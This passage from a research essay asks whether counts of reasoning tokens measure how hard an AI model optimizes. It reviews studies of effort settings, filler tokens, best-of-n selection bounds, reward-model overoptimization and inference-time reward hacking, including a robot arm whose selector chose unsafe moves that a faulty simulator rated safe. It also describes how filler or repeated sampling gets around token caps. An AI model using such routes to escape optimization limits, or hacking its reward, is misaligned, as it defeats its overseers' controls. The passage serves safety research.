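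In one of their examples, GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort gave two responses to the same geometry problem. The correct response had 3,725 tokens and a ratio of 19.0 per cent, or about 710 deep-thinking tokens. The other had 27,724 tokens and a ratio of 13.9 per cent, or about 3,850 deep-thinking tokens, and ended in a wrong guess. The failed attempt had the lower ratio but took more than five times as much effort, measured by the total number of deep-thinking tokens. The ratio may be a good sign that reasoning is going well, but it doesn't measure how much optimization took place.

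Another result suggests that the ratio captures something present from the start of a response. Chen and colleagues took 48 responses per question on AIME 2025 and held a vote among the half with the highest ratios. GPT-OSS-120B scored 94.0 per cent with this method, and 94.7 per cent when the ratio was calculated from only the first 50 tokens of each response, even though 50 tokens are too few to show how much work a response of several thousand will involve.

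### Length and the structure of reasoning

In *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models*, Berdoz and colleagues asked whether longer reasoning is better or worse organized. They converted open models' reasoning on logic puzzles into graphs. Each node is a claim about the puzzle, such as the content of one cell, and each arrow points from one claim to another that the model derived from it. Software then checked the claims against the puzzle.

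Their measure of efficiency treats the reasoning as a flow through this graph. The flow starts evenly across the claims that don't depend on others, and divides equally wherever several arrows leave a claim. For a graph of N claims and a solution that takes S claims to state,

efficiency = (log N − H) / (log N − log S),

where H is the entropy of the flow, a measure of how widely it spreads. Take a graph of 200 claims and a solution of 20. If the flow covers all 200 evenly, the efficiency is 0. If it covers only 20 evenly, the efficiency is 1, and with 60 it is about 0.52.

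On solved puzzles, the correlation between this efficiency and the number of tokens was −0.05, indistinguishable from zero. Both long and short reasoning could be focused or diffuse. The extra tokens went largely into checking, and the number of tokens had a correlation of 0.53 with the amount of verification relative to the reasoning that led to the solution. The graphs are imperfect because language models extracted the claims and the links between them. The researchers inspected 200 of the links by hand and judged 75.5 per cent fully correct under a strict standard.

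Efficiency is different from optimization, so the near-zero correlation isn't evidence against the proxy. The finding about checking is more relevant because it supports the assumption that extra computation goes into searching for answers or testing them. But much of this checking was in addition to the reasoning that produced the solution, so it may have added little to the result, as in Google's example of the quadratic equation.

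### When more effort lowers accuracy

*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or want. The hardest of its three benchmarks, HiToM, uses stories in which characters move an object between containers and leave the room at different times. The questions involve beliefs about other people's beliefs, up to four levels deep. When the researchers raised the effort setting of OpenAI's o3 from lowest to highest, its accuracy on HiToM fell from 0.838 to 0.693. The setting made almost no difference on the two easier benchmarks.

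Qwen3-8B also did better with less reasoning. On HiToM, it scored 0.481 with no separate limit on its reasoning, 0.558 with reasoning turned off, and 0.706 when the researchers stopped its reasoning at 1,500 tokens and made it answer. Some reasoning therefore helped, and the best limit varied between models and benchmarks.

Another possible explanation for these results is the maximum output of 2,048 tokens that Gong and colleagues set wherever a model allowed it. If this limit applied to o3, higher effort would have left more responses without an answer, and accuracy would have fallen even if the reasoning was sound. DeepSeek-R1's results give some reason to suspect this, since its errors on HiToM cluster at 8,000 to 10,000 characters, or roughly 2,048 tokens at four or five characters per token. The limit could also explain the gain from stopping Qwen3-8B at 1,500 tokens, if its longer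 responses had been reaching it. Repeating the experiment with a much higher limit would settle whether the limit caused these results.

Gong and colleagues point to two causes. The first is long deliberation itself. Theory-of-mind questions offer few intermediate steps that a model can check, so they argue that further reasoning tends to add noise and often overwrites a correct first impression. The second is the question format. HiToM lists possible answers, and they observed models looking for reasons to pick one instead of following the story. When they removed the list, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy rose from 0.549 to 0.691. If o3 also looked for reasons to pick a listed answer, its additional reasoning still went into search, but much of that search was for a plausible option.

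### From accuracy to optimization

The negative correlations between length and accuracy don't show that a limit on tokens would improve results. A model that reaches a good answer quickly is less likely to continue, so its long responses include many in which it was stuck, and stopping those sooner wouldn't necessarily help. To measure the effect of a limit, researchers have to change the length themselves, as they do with effort settings and caps.

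Those experiments gave mixed results. More effort helped GPT-OSS-120B with mathematics and science, had almost no effect on o3 on the easier theory-of-mind benchmarks, and was associated with lower accuracy on HiToM. Even a clear drop in accuracy would not prove that a model was optimizing less. If the extra reasoning on HiToM went into making one of the listed options look plausible, the model may have optimized harder for the wrong thing. Accuracy can't distinguish this from a model losing track of the story. Telling them apart would require a separate measure of how plausible each option looked to the model, which Gong and colleagues did not have.

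The experiments also did not include open-ended goals, which matter most for mild optimization, so they don't show how far a model gets toward such a goal as its reasoning grows longer.

The peaks in accuracy make it harder to limit optimization by capping reasoning length. If a model does best at a moderate length but normally writes more, a cap can improve its results. The cap on Qwen3-8B may have done this, and training models to reason more briefly has sometimes improved results in experiments too. A cap meant to weaken a model would have to be below the peak, which would have to be found for each model and each kind of task.

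## Larger models that do more per token

The comparisons so far varied only how long the same model reasoned. Users can also switch models, and 1,000 reasoning tokens don't represent the same amount of optimization in two different models.

Two models in *OckBench* used similar numbers of tokens but very different amounts of computation. On its 200 problems in mathematics, coding and science, Qwen3.6-27B averaged 55,329 tokens per problem and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B averaged 57,655, a difference of 4 per cent. Qwen3.6-27B is a dense model, which uses all of its parameters for every token. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, and "A3B" in its name means that about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters are active for each token. At 2 operations per active parameter per token, the dense model performed about 3.0 quadrillion operations per problem and the mixture-of-experts model about 0.35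 quadrillion. The dense model therefore used more than eight times as much computation, but it solved 52.0 per cent of the problems, compared with 47.5 per cent for the other model.

### Computation and success in one family of models

Multiplying tokens by active parameters isn't enough to repair the count, as the earlier Qwen3.5 family shows. The token counts and accuracies below come from *OckBench*, and the operations are 2 × active parameters × tokens.

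| Model | Active parameters | Tokens per problem | Problems solved | Trillion operations per problem | Trillion operations per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 billion | 116,222 | 21.5% | 2,092 | 9,730 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 3 billion | 43,364 | 46.0% | 260 | 566 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 10 billion | 23,554 | 53.5% | 471 | 881 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 17 billion | 26,178 | 67.5% | 890 | 1,319 |

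The largest model does nearly twice as much computation per token as the 9-billion-parameter model, but it writes far fewer tokens, so it uses less computation in total (about 0.9 quadrillion operations, compared with 2.1 quadrillion). It also solves three times as many problems. From the smallest model to the largest, token counts and total computation fall while the success rate rises.

Some of this gap comes from how the benchmark works. *OckBench* deliberately includes the problems on which token use varied most between models. It also has each model always choose its most probable next token, which can make weak models get stuck repeating themselves. Qwen3.5-9B averaged 200,282 tokens on the mathematics problems and solved 9 per cent of them, so many of those responses were probably loops. It solved half of the 40 science problems, but even there it used more computation than the largest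 model (about 670 trillion operations against 420 trillion), which solved 67.5 per cent.

Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's results are harder to explain by loops alone. It uses a third as many parameters per token as the 9-billion-parameter model and an eighth of the computation per problem, yet solves more than twice as many problems. It has more total parameters, and different tokens can use different subnetworks, which gives the model more room to store what it learned in training. The two models may also have had different training, and the benchmark can't separate the effect of training from that of size.

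Models of the same size can also differ in how much they do per token. *OckBench* tested this with two versions of Qwen3-4B, one trained for long reasoning and one for direct answers. The researchers averaged their weights, taking 60 per cent from the first and 40 per cent from the second. On mathematics, the reasoning version solved 22.0 per cent of the problems using 27,238 tokens per problem, and the averaged model solved 20.0 per cent using 12,092. Both used the same computation per token, so the difference must come from the values of their weights.

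Computation used while answering is therefore also an incomplete measure, because it leaves out the amortized optimization done in training. Ranking the Qwen3.5 family by operations per problem would put the 9-billion-parameter model first. That may be a fair ranking of effort, but this model had the worst results.

### Trading model size for longer reasoning

Researchers could measure how far longer reasoning can replace a larger network by taking models from one family, varying the effort setting on each, and recording how much computation each needs to reach the same accuracy. The *OckBench* results include a few pairs of models that come close to this comparison, though nobody deliberately adjusted the reasoning lengths.

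In mathematics, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B solved 45 of 100 problems and Qwen3.5-122B-A10B solved 44. The smaller model wrote more than twice as many tokens (72,916 against 33,166) but used about a third less computation. Its longer reasoning may have made up for its smaller size. In science, the two models had equal accuracy and almost equal token counts. In coding, both wrote just under 14,000 tokens, but the smaller model solved 41.7 per cent of the problems and the larger solved 68.3 per cent. Because the smaller model didn't reason for longer in coding, this result doesn't show whether longer reasoning could have made up for its size there.

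OpenAI's GPT-5.5 shows the other side of the trade, a strong model at low effort. Within this one model the token count follows success closely:

| GPT-5.5 effort setting | Tokens per problem | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| none | 260 | 26.0% |
| low | 1,603 | 75.0% |
| medium | 4,692 | 86.0% |
| high | 10,018 | 88.5% |
| xhigh | 13,271 | 90.0% |

These figures are good evidence for the proxy within a single model, with most of the gain in the first couple of thousand tokens. The relation doesn't hold between models. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight Chinese model, also solved 75.0 per cent of the problems, but used 42,243 tokens per problem, 26 times as many as GPT-5.5 at low effort. With the effort setting at none, GPT-5.5 solved more problems than Qwen3.5-9B, which wrote 447 times as much. OpenAI doesn't publish the size of GPT-5.5, so outsiders can't tell how much of its advantage comes from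 more computation per token and how much from better training.

These gaps matter to anyone who wants to limit optimization with a single token cap for all models. A cap of 20,000 tokens would not affect most of GPT-5.5's responses at medium effort, but it would probably cut off a large share of those from Qwen3.5-9B, the weakest model. A user whose small model kept reaching the cap could also switch to a stronger one, get better results and report a lower count.

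### Answers without written reasoning

If the reasoning-token count measured optimization across models, all models would score zero when they write no reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, measured how much models actually differ in this case in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025). He assembled 907 fairly easy competition problems, mostly from an American middle-school contest and Hungarian high-school ones, and told models to give only the number. For Anthropic's models, he started the reply with "Answer:" so that the model had to continue with the answer.

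Claude Haiku 3 solved 9.7 per cent of the problems this way, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 30.2 per cent and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.2 per cent. When Greenblatt let Opus 4.5 use 12,000 reasoning tokens, it solved 90.6 per cent. Reasoning doubled Opus 4.5's success rate, but even without reasoning it solved more than four times as many problems as Haiku 3.

A network may store some answers outright. Greenblatt first tried well-known collections of competition problems and found that Opus 4.5 solved 80 to 90 per cent of them without reasoning, no matter how hard they were. He took this as a sign of memorization and dropped those collections. On the new set, the success rate falls steadily as problems get harder, as one would expect if the model is working something out. He thinks most of these problems appear somewhere in the training data, though probably not next to their answers.

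In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, also from December 2025, Greenblatt measured this ability by how long problems take people to solve. "CoT" stands for chain of thought, or written reasoning. A model's time horizon is the human solving time for problems the model gets right half the time. For Opus 4.5 answering immediately, it was about 3.5 minutes. One problem in this range, which Opus 4.5 solved, asks how many ways police can handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles together in pairs (7 × 5 × 3 × 1 = 105). Opus 4.5 failed on another, which asks how many three-digit palindromes are multiples of 11.

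Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 itself, with reasoning turned on, to estimate how long each problem would take a typical student who qualifies for the AIME, a selective American competition. He didn't time any people, but he considers the estimates roughly reasonable. Success falls steadily as estimated time rises, which supports the order in which the estimates rank the problems but not the accuracy of the times themselves. If every estimate were double the true time, the curve would have the same shape and the true horizon would be under two minutes.

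Questions that chain facts together test the same ability with less arithmetic. One question in Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (2026) is which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. To answer immediately, the model has to recall 86 and use it to find radon without writing 86 down. Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60 per cent of these two-step questions and 34 per cent of three-step ones, while Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 31 per cent of the two-step ones.

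How well a model has learned facts seems to affect whether it can combine them without written steps. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) trained models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts, so that no model could have seen the combined answer before. Without written steps, the models failed to combine two invented facts but could succeed when one was a real fact they already knew. Apparently, a model can store a fact without being able to use it this way inside a forward pass.

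Newer models can do more computation without writing out the steps. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) turned reasoning off in 13 models and gave them arithmetic expressions with five to seven nested operations. GPT-5.2 got 23.2 per cent right and GPT-5.5 got 99.8 per cent. The interface for these two models doesn't let researchers write the start of the reply, and Baherwani and colleagues warn that this may have affected which responses they could use. If the jump is even roughly right, models stopped needing written steps for this task within a few versions. A token limit set for GPT-5.2 would then not restrict GPT-5.5 on that task.

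### Filler tokens

A model can use more than one token position to work on its answer, even when it writes no reasoning. When Greenblatt put meaningless tokens, such as the numbers from 1 to 300, between the problem and the answer, Opus 4.5's score on the competition problems rose from 45.2 to 51.0 per cent. Dots, nonsense Latin and repeating the problem five times worked about as well as counting. The gain was larger on generated arithmetic, where adding the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler raised the score from 46.8 to 58.7 per cent.

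The numbers contain no information about the problem, but the network still runs all its layers at each of their positions. At every layer, the computation at a position can use the previous layer's output there and at earlier positions. The network can therefore use a filler position after the question to work on part of the problem and store the result in hidden states that are available at the answer position. It can't do this with filler placed before the question, because those positions have no access to later tokens. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found no gain from such filler on their tasks.

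Filler tokens add much more width than depth. In a 60-layer network, information passes through at most 60 layers between the question and the answer, no matter how many filler tokens come between them. With written reasoning, the last layer's output becomes a token that is fed back into the first layer. Ten reasoning tokens can therefore link about 600 layers of computation in sequence, while ten filler tokens add computation in parallel, each through the same 60 layers. Filler should help when the network can work on parts of a problem in parallel, and do little when each step depends on the previous one.

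Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, built a task to fit this description. The model gets a list of two-digit items and must decide whether there are three whose first digits sum to a multiple of 10 and whose second digits do too. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three qualify, since 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both equal 10. Each filler position can add two items, and the next layer can look for a third that completes the sum. The model can process all the pairs in parallel because none depends on another's result. The answer position then only has to check whether any filler position found a third item.

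A small transformer with 34 million parameters and four layers learned a version of this task perfectly with dots as filler. Without them it failed on longer lists, even after five times as many training steps. To learn to use the dots, however, the model had to train on worked solutions that split the task into independent sums. It did not learn to use them from solutions in which later steps depended on earlier results, as they usually do when people reason. Pfau and colleagues also explain that transformers with filler remain in TC⁰, a class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve, as long as the amount of filler grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the input. Long enough written reasoning lets them solve problems beyond that class, such as whether a path connects two points in a graph.

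Pfau and colleagues review tests from 2023 in which two commercial models, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, did no better with filler than when they answered immediately. Greenblatt's results suggest that those models were too weak. The earliest model he found to benefit measurably from filler or repetition was Claude Opus 3, from 2024, and nobody appears to have trained it to do so. Haiku 3 and GPT-3.5 showed no clear gain.

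Brauer and colleagues studied what two open-weight models compute at the filler positions. On short systems of equations, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31 to 61 per cent and Kimi K2's from 18 to 36 per cent. They converted the hidden states at each layer into token predictions, much as Chen and colleagues did to find deep-thinking tokens. When DeepSeek V3 had to add the atomic numbers of two elements, the first number appeared early in the filler, the second later, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both numbers still appeared but the sum did not.

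To check that the model used these values, researchers copied the filler's stored state from one problem into another that differed only in an intermediate value. With systems of equations, the copy changed the model's answer in 35 per cent of cases, and in 6 per cent the model gave the other problem's answer. The intermediate values also appeared in the same order, from earlier layers to later ones, as when the model solved the equations without filler. With written reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. The filler computation thus looked more like a single forward pass spread over extra positions than like silent step-by-step reasoning, although this comparison rests on one task. It also explains how filler can help with equations that form a chain, since the chain was short enough to fit within the layers.

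Extra computation on the question doesn't explain every gain. Baherwani and colleagues found in one test that Qwen3-235B got better at multiplication even when they blocked the filler positions from reading the question, so those positions can't have been working on it. The filler may have changed how the answer position distributed its attention. The kind of filler matters more in some models than in others. Lists of animals or colours made Qwen3.5-397B abandon the answer format, and its multiplication score fell from about 90 per cent to nearly zero. In Greenblatt's arithmetic test, counting to 100 lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score from 53.2 to 31.8 per cent, while repeating the problem raised it to 68.3 per cent.

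Putting filler in the prompt gets around a limit on reasoning tokens, because prompt text counts as input and leaves the reasoning-token count at zero. The gain is small, since Greenblatt estimates that filler or repetition lengthens a capable model's time horizon by a factor of only about 1.3. Most of the benefit of ordinary written reasoning depends on what the model writes and on its chance to build on each step, rather than on the extra positions the network gets to compute in. Filler also adds positions, but it raised Opus 4.5's score by only about 6 points, and 3,000 numbers did no better than 300, while real reasoning raised the score by 45. This supports the premise that reasoning tokens do useful work within one model.

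## Many samples and a selector

A user can improve a result without switching models or lengthening the reasoning, by asking the same question many times and keeping the best response. Best-of-n does this in four steps:

1. The model writes a complete response, with its own reasoning section and visible answer.
2. It does so again until there are n responses, each written without access to the others.
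3. A selector scores every response.
4. The system returns the response with the highest score and discards the rest.

Suppose a developer caps the reasoning section at 2,000 tokens. A user can still use 2 million reasoning tokens by drawing 1,000 responses, because the cap doesn't limit the number of responses. The response that the user keeps may be shorter than average. In Hassid and colleagues' mathematics tests, a model's shortest responses tended to be more accurate, so a selector that keeps the shortest can both improve the result and lower the reported token count.

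### How far selection moves the output

Researchers usually measure the strength of the selection by the KL divergence between the responses that best-of-n returns and the base policy. In nats, the formula is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula above follows from ranking every response the base policy could write by the selector's score, with positions u running from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). A single response is equally likely to fall anywhere on this scale. The best of n falls below u only if all n responses do, which has probability uⁿ. Best-of-n therefore multiplies the probability of a response at position u by n·uⁿ⁻¹. The formula is the average logarithm of this factor over the responses best-of-n returns.

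For n = 16, ln 16 − 15/16 is 1.84 nats, or 2.65 bits. For n = 1,000, ln 1,000 − 999/1,000 is 5.91 nats, or 8.52 bits. The table assumes that every response uses 2,000 reasoning tokens.

| Samples (n) | Reasoning tokens per response | Reasoning tokens in total | KL divergence (nats) | KL divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2,000 | 8,000 | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| 16 | 2,000 | 32,000 | 1.84 | 2.65 |
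| 256 | 2,000 | 512,000 | 4.55 | 6.56 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 2 million | 5.91 | 8.52 |
| 60,000 | 2,000 | 120 million | 10.00 | 14.43 |

Neither the token count per response nor the total count is a good measure here. The count per response stays the same while the KL divergence rises from 0 to more than 14 bits. The total count rises much faster than the divergence. Going from 16 samples to 1,000 multiplies the total tokens by 62.5 but the divergence by only 3.2. Once the number of samples is large, each doubling of the total tokens adds about one bit of divergence.

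Yudkowsky's measure of optimization grows at the same slow rate. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the best of n samples beats a fresh sample at most n/(n + 1) of the time. Without ties, about one fresh sample in 17 scores higher than the best of 16, or 4.1 bits. For the best of 1,000, it is one in 1,001, or 10.0 bits. Both figures are about 1.4 bits above the KL divergence.

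The KL formula is an upper bound, as Beirami and colleagues show, though many papers have treated it as exact. The derivation assumes a continuous scale on which no two samples tie, but a language model can write the same response twice. If no response has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ nats. With 16 samples and δ of one in a million, that is less than 0.0005 nats. A particular text of 2,000 tokens is usually far less likely than that δ, so the formula is nearly exact when a selector gives finely graded scores to whole texts.

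The formula can greatly overestimate the divergence when the selector distinguishes only a few outcomes. In an example from Beirami and colleagues, a model produces one of two outputs with equal probability and the selector prefers one of them. The divergence can never exceed 1 bit, but the formula gives 8.52 bits for 1,000 samples. A checker that only passes or fails responses also limits the divergence, even if all the texts differ, because it doesn't rank the responses that pass. If the base policy is right a quarter of the time, selecting from 16 responses with a perfect checker gives 1.90 bits, while the formula gives 2.65. Further samples can add only another 0.10 bits, although each uses as many tokens as the first.

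The upper bound is still useful for mild optimization because it holds for any selector. The factor n·uⁿ⁻¹ never exceeds n, so best-of-n can't make any kind of response more than n times as likely. If the base policy writes a dangerous plan once in a million responses, best-of-16 returns one at most 16 times in a million, even if the selector scores such plans highest. Capping the number of samples therefore limits optimization in a way that capping tokens per response doesn't. The guarantee requires an acceptable base policy and only one round of selection. Wahi (2026) adds in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that the guarantee disappears if n can grow freely, because a logarithm grows without limit, though slowly.

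### What the selector adds

Without a selector, extra samples use tokens but add no optimization. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, note that choosing at random among the samples is the same as sampling once from the base policy. A user who draws 1,000 responses and picks one at random uses 2 million tokens, as many as best-of-1,000 does, for a KL divergence of zero.

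Voting is a selector that needs no outside judge. The system collects the final answers and returns the most common one. As the number of samples grows, the result converges on the answer the base policy gives most often. If the correct answer is the most common, with a probability of 40 per cent, enough samples make it nearly certain and add up to 1.3 bits. If the correct answer has a probability of 25 per cent and a common mistake has 35 per cent, more samples make the mistake nearly certain. Voting therefore can't find a brilliant solution that appears once in a thousand attempts, or an equally rare way to cheat.

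A reward model can find both, since it scores each response separately and a rare response can win. Whether this helps depends on why the response scored well. A proof checker such as Lean is stricter, since it checks every step of a proof written in its formal language and rejects the proof if any step fails. More attempts by the model don't make a wrong proof more likely to pass. People still have to check that the formal statement is the one they meant to prove.

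*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) compares a perfect checker with an imperfect scorer. With a perfect checker, the system succeeds if at least one response is correct. If each of n responses has a small probability p of being correct, the probability of success is about 1 − e^(−np). For a problem that the model solves once in a thousand attempts, the system succeeds 63 per cent of the time with 1,000 samples and more than 99 per cent of the time with 5,000.

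With an imperfect scorer, the highest-scoring correct response also has to beat the highest-scoring wrong one. Yano and colleagues work out what happens when the scores of each group follow a bell curve. With few samples, the group with the higher average tends to win. With many, the group with the wider spread does, because the winner comes from the extreme end of the curve. If correct responses have the higher average but wrong ones have the wider spread, accuracy rises at first and eventually falls towards zero. The best wrong score catches up with the best correct one near

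n* = exp[(difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in spreads)²)],

where the spreads are standard deviations. If correct responses score 1 point higher on average, with a spread of 1.0 against 1.3 for wrong ones, n* is about 260. If the wrong ones have a spread of 1.5, it is about 7. A small change in the scorer can therefore decide whether a hundred samples help or hurt. Even when correct responses have the wider spread, the failure rate shrinks only as a power of n, and not exponentially as it does with a perfect checker.

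### Overoptimization curves

Gao and colleagues measured the standard curves for overoptimization in 2022. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model instead. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, used the smaller models to select responses, and took the large model's scores as the true quality of those responses.

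True quality rose with n and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the results for best-of-n fit

gain in true quality = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and is back to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. If a reward model works best with 16 samples, the formula implies that about 4,200 samples would erase the whole gain. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it with up to 60,000 samples and found that it predicted the results well. Larger reward models, and more data to train them on, led to better true quality.

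True quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and so at almost the same n, whether the responses came from a model with 1.2 billion parameters or one with 6 billion. The larger model does about five times as much computation per token, so in this experiment the number of samples was a better guide than computation to when optimization became harmful.

For reinforcement learning, the gain followed a different formula, d(α − β ln d), and the same KL divergence represented much less optimization than in best-of-n. Best-of-n stays close to the base policy, and its divergence grows with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each step builds on the policy from the step before, and the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against comparing the two methods by KL divergence. The figures in the table above apply only to best-of-n.

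Later experiments that measured quality by correctness found the same decline. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, drew up to 512 responses per question from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and used a reward model to choose among them. On school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3 per cent and fell to 71.5 per cent at 512 samples. On a varied set of hard reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3 per cent to 1.7 per cent at 512 samples.

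Selection can also go wrong when it relies on a flawed simulation. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, had a model propose up to 75 movements for a robot arm, with a simulator predicting which would be safe and useful. They then introduced errors into the simulator. In one group of tasks near simulated human hands, the robot finished safely in 82 per cent of trials with 30 candidates but only 70 per cent with 75. They highlighted this group because the effect was large, and it has only 50 trials at each setting. Over all 60 tasks, going from 1 candidate to 75 still raised safe completion slightly, from 43.8 to 47.0 per cent, compared with 49.8 per cent for an accurate simulator. Larger pools did contain more unsafe movements that looked safe in the faulty simulator, and no filter based on the same simulator could remove them.

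An imperfect selector doesn't always make true quality decline as n grows. In Wahi's example, a scorer adds the same bonus to every response. All its scores are wrong, but the ranking is right, so best-of-n still picks the best response. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proves under fairly general conditions that true quality has at most one turning point as n grows. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The total token count increases in all four cases.

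### Softer forms of best-of-n

Best-of-n always picks the response with the top score, which is often the score that overstates quality the most. Khalaf and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) introduces a rule that draws n responses and picks one at random, with probability proportional to e^(β × score). At β = 0 every response has the same chance, which gives the base policy. As β grows, the rule approaches ordinary best-of-n.

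With β fixed, drawing more samples brings the result closer to the base policy reweighted by e^(β × score), which has the same form as the Boltzmann optimizer in the railway example, with β in place of k. The number of samples affects only how closely the system approximates this target, while β sets how hard it optimizes. Suppose two outputs are equally likely under the base policy and have scores of 0 and 1. At β = 2, the better output has a probability of at most 88 per cent, and the KL divergence never exceeds 0.47 bits, however many samples the system draws. Two systems can therefore spend the same number of tokens on the same question but optimize by different amounts because they use different values of β.

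Aminian and colleagues find that soft selection helps most when the reward model is poor. It helped a little in Khattar and colleagues' robot experiments. With 75 candidates and a simulated arm that responded too weakly, the best setting raised safe completion from 48.7 to 53.0 per cent. With noise in the positions of objects, safe completion rose only from 44.5 to 45.8 per cent. No single value of β was best for every kind of error.

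Khalaf and colleagues propose a way to find the setting at which true quality peaks, but it needs example responses with both the selector's score and the true score. Yano and colleagues avoid the need for true scores by fitting two bell curves to the selector's scores, treating the higher-scoring curve as the correct responses, and stopping early if the wrong responses are about to score as high as the correct ones. This method fails if the selector gives wrong answers higher scores on average.

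Yu and colleagues change the scores instead. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses, then subtract a penalty from a response's score when the prediction is poor. A poor prediction suggests that the response is unusual, and the reward model is more likely to misjudge unusual responses. At 512 samples, this raised accuracy on the school mathematics problems from 71.5 to 81.1 per cent. On the hard reasoning tasks, selecting by the penalty alone gave 22.1 per cent, which was twice as much as combining it with the reward model and also better than using the reward model alone.

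### Selection at every turn

OpenAI's "pro" mode is a commercial example of extra work that the effort setting doesn't control. Research on agents describes such work in more detail. An agent works in turns, issuing a command, reading the output and deciding what to do next. Applying best-of-n to whole attempts requires n copies of the environment, which is impractical when the agent works on a user's own computer. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) applies it at every turn instead. One model proposes several commands, a second model picks one, and only that command runs.

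On a set of long tasks in a computer terminal, this improved accuracy by 5 to 10 per cent with four or eight candidates, while two candidates made little difference. The agents also took substantially fewer turns, so the record of a finished task is shorter, even though the system generated several commands for each one in the record and used more tokens to choose between them. Bhandari and colleagues call the extra computation substantial and regard the method as more of a thought experiment than a practical approach.

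Some of the improvement may come from the selecting model's own ability. On their own, the two models that proposed commands solve about 47 and 73 per cent of the tasks, and the two that selected commands solve about 82 and 88 per cent. A stronger selector adds skill that the weaker model doesn't have, and a count of the weaker model's reasoning tokens leaves out the stronger model's work.

The number of candidates limits optimization much less when selection happens at every turn than when it happens once per task. By the chain rule, the KL divergence of a whole task is the sum of the divergences at each turn. Choosing among eight candidates adds at most 1.74 bits, so a task of 50 turns can reach 87 bits. Picking the best of eight complete 50-turn attempts generates about as many commands but adds at most 1.74 bits in total. The true figure for turn-level selection is probably well below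 87 bits, since an agent often proposes the same command more than once. Choosing once among eight attempts also guarantees that no outcome becomes more than eight times as likely, but with selection at every turn that limit rises to a factor of 8⁵⁰.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

In September 2026, OpenAI used parallel agents to solve the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*, roughly 10,000 agents worked for about 88 hours and used about 130 billion output tokens to prove that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. This averages about 13 million tokens per agent, far more than the tens of thousands in a long reasoning section.

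OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes dividing agents into groups whose members could communicate with each other. OpenAI gave the groups different versions of the problem, some asking for a proof and others for a disproof. Nearly 100 agents solved a related question about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. Later it used its coding tool, Codex, to gather the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. After the agents found the proof, another model took 17 hours to write it in Lean and check it.

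Selecting one result from 10,000 independent agents would have given a KL divergence of at most 8.2 nats, or 11.8 bits. That limit doesn't apply to this effort because selection happened repeatedly. People chose which problem to concentrate on, Codex chose which ideas to spread, and each new round started from material kept from an earlier one. OpenAI also switched partway through to a version of the model with more training, which added optimization through the weights. Nobody knows how likely one agent working alone would have been to find the proof, so the number of bits can't be calculated.

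Outside ideas may also have contributed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster has questioned how OpenAI came to use an approach similar to his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw that work, but can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. Any such help would be another kind of optimization not included in the 130 billion tokens.

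The agents used about 300 billion output tokens on all the problems they attempted, including Navier–Stokes. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) calculates that this many tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. Live Science reports that OpenAI also gave $15 million as its estimate of what a similar effort would cost a customer, so the estimate probably covers all the problems. At the same price per token, the 130 billion tokens for Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million. This fits Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), which reports that OpenAI executives mentioned "millions of dollars".

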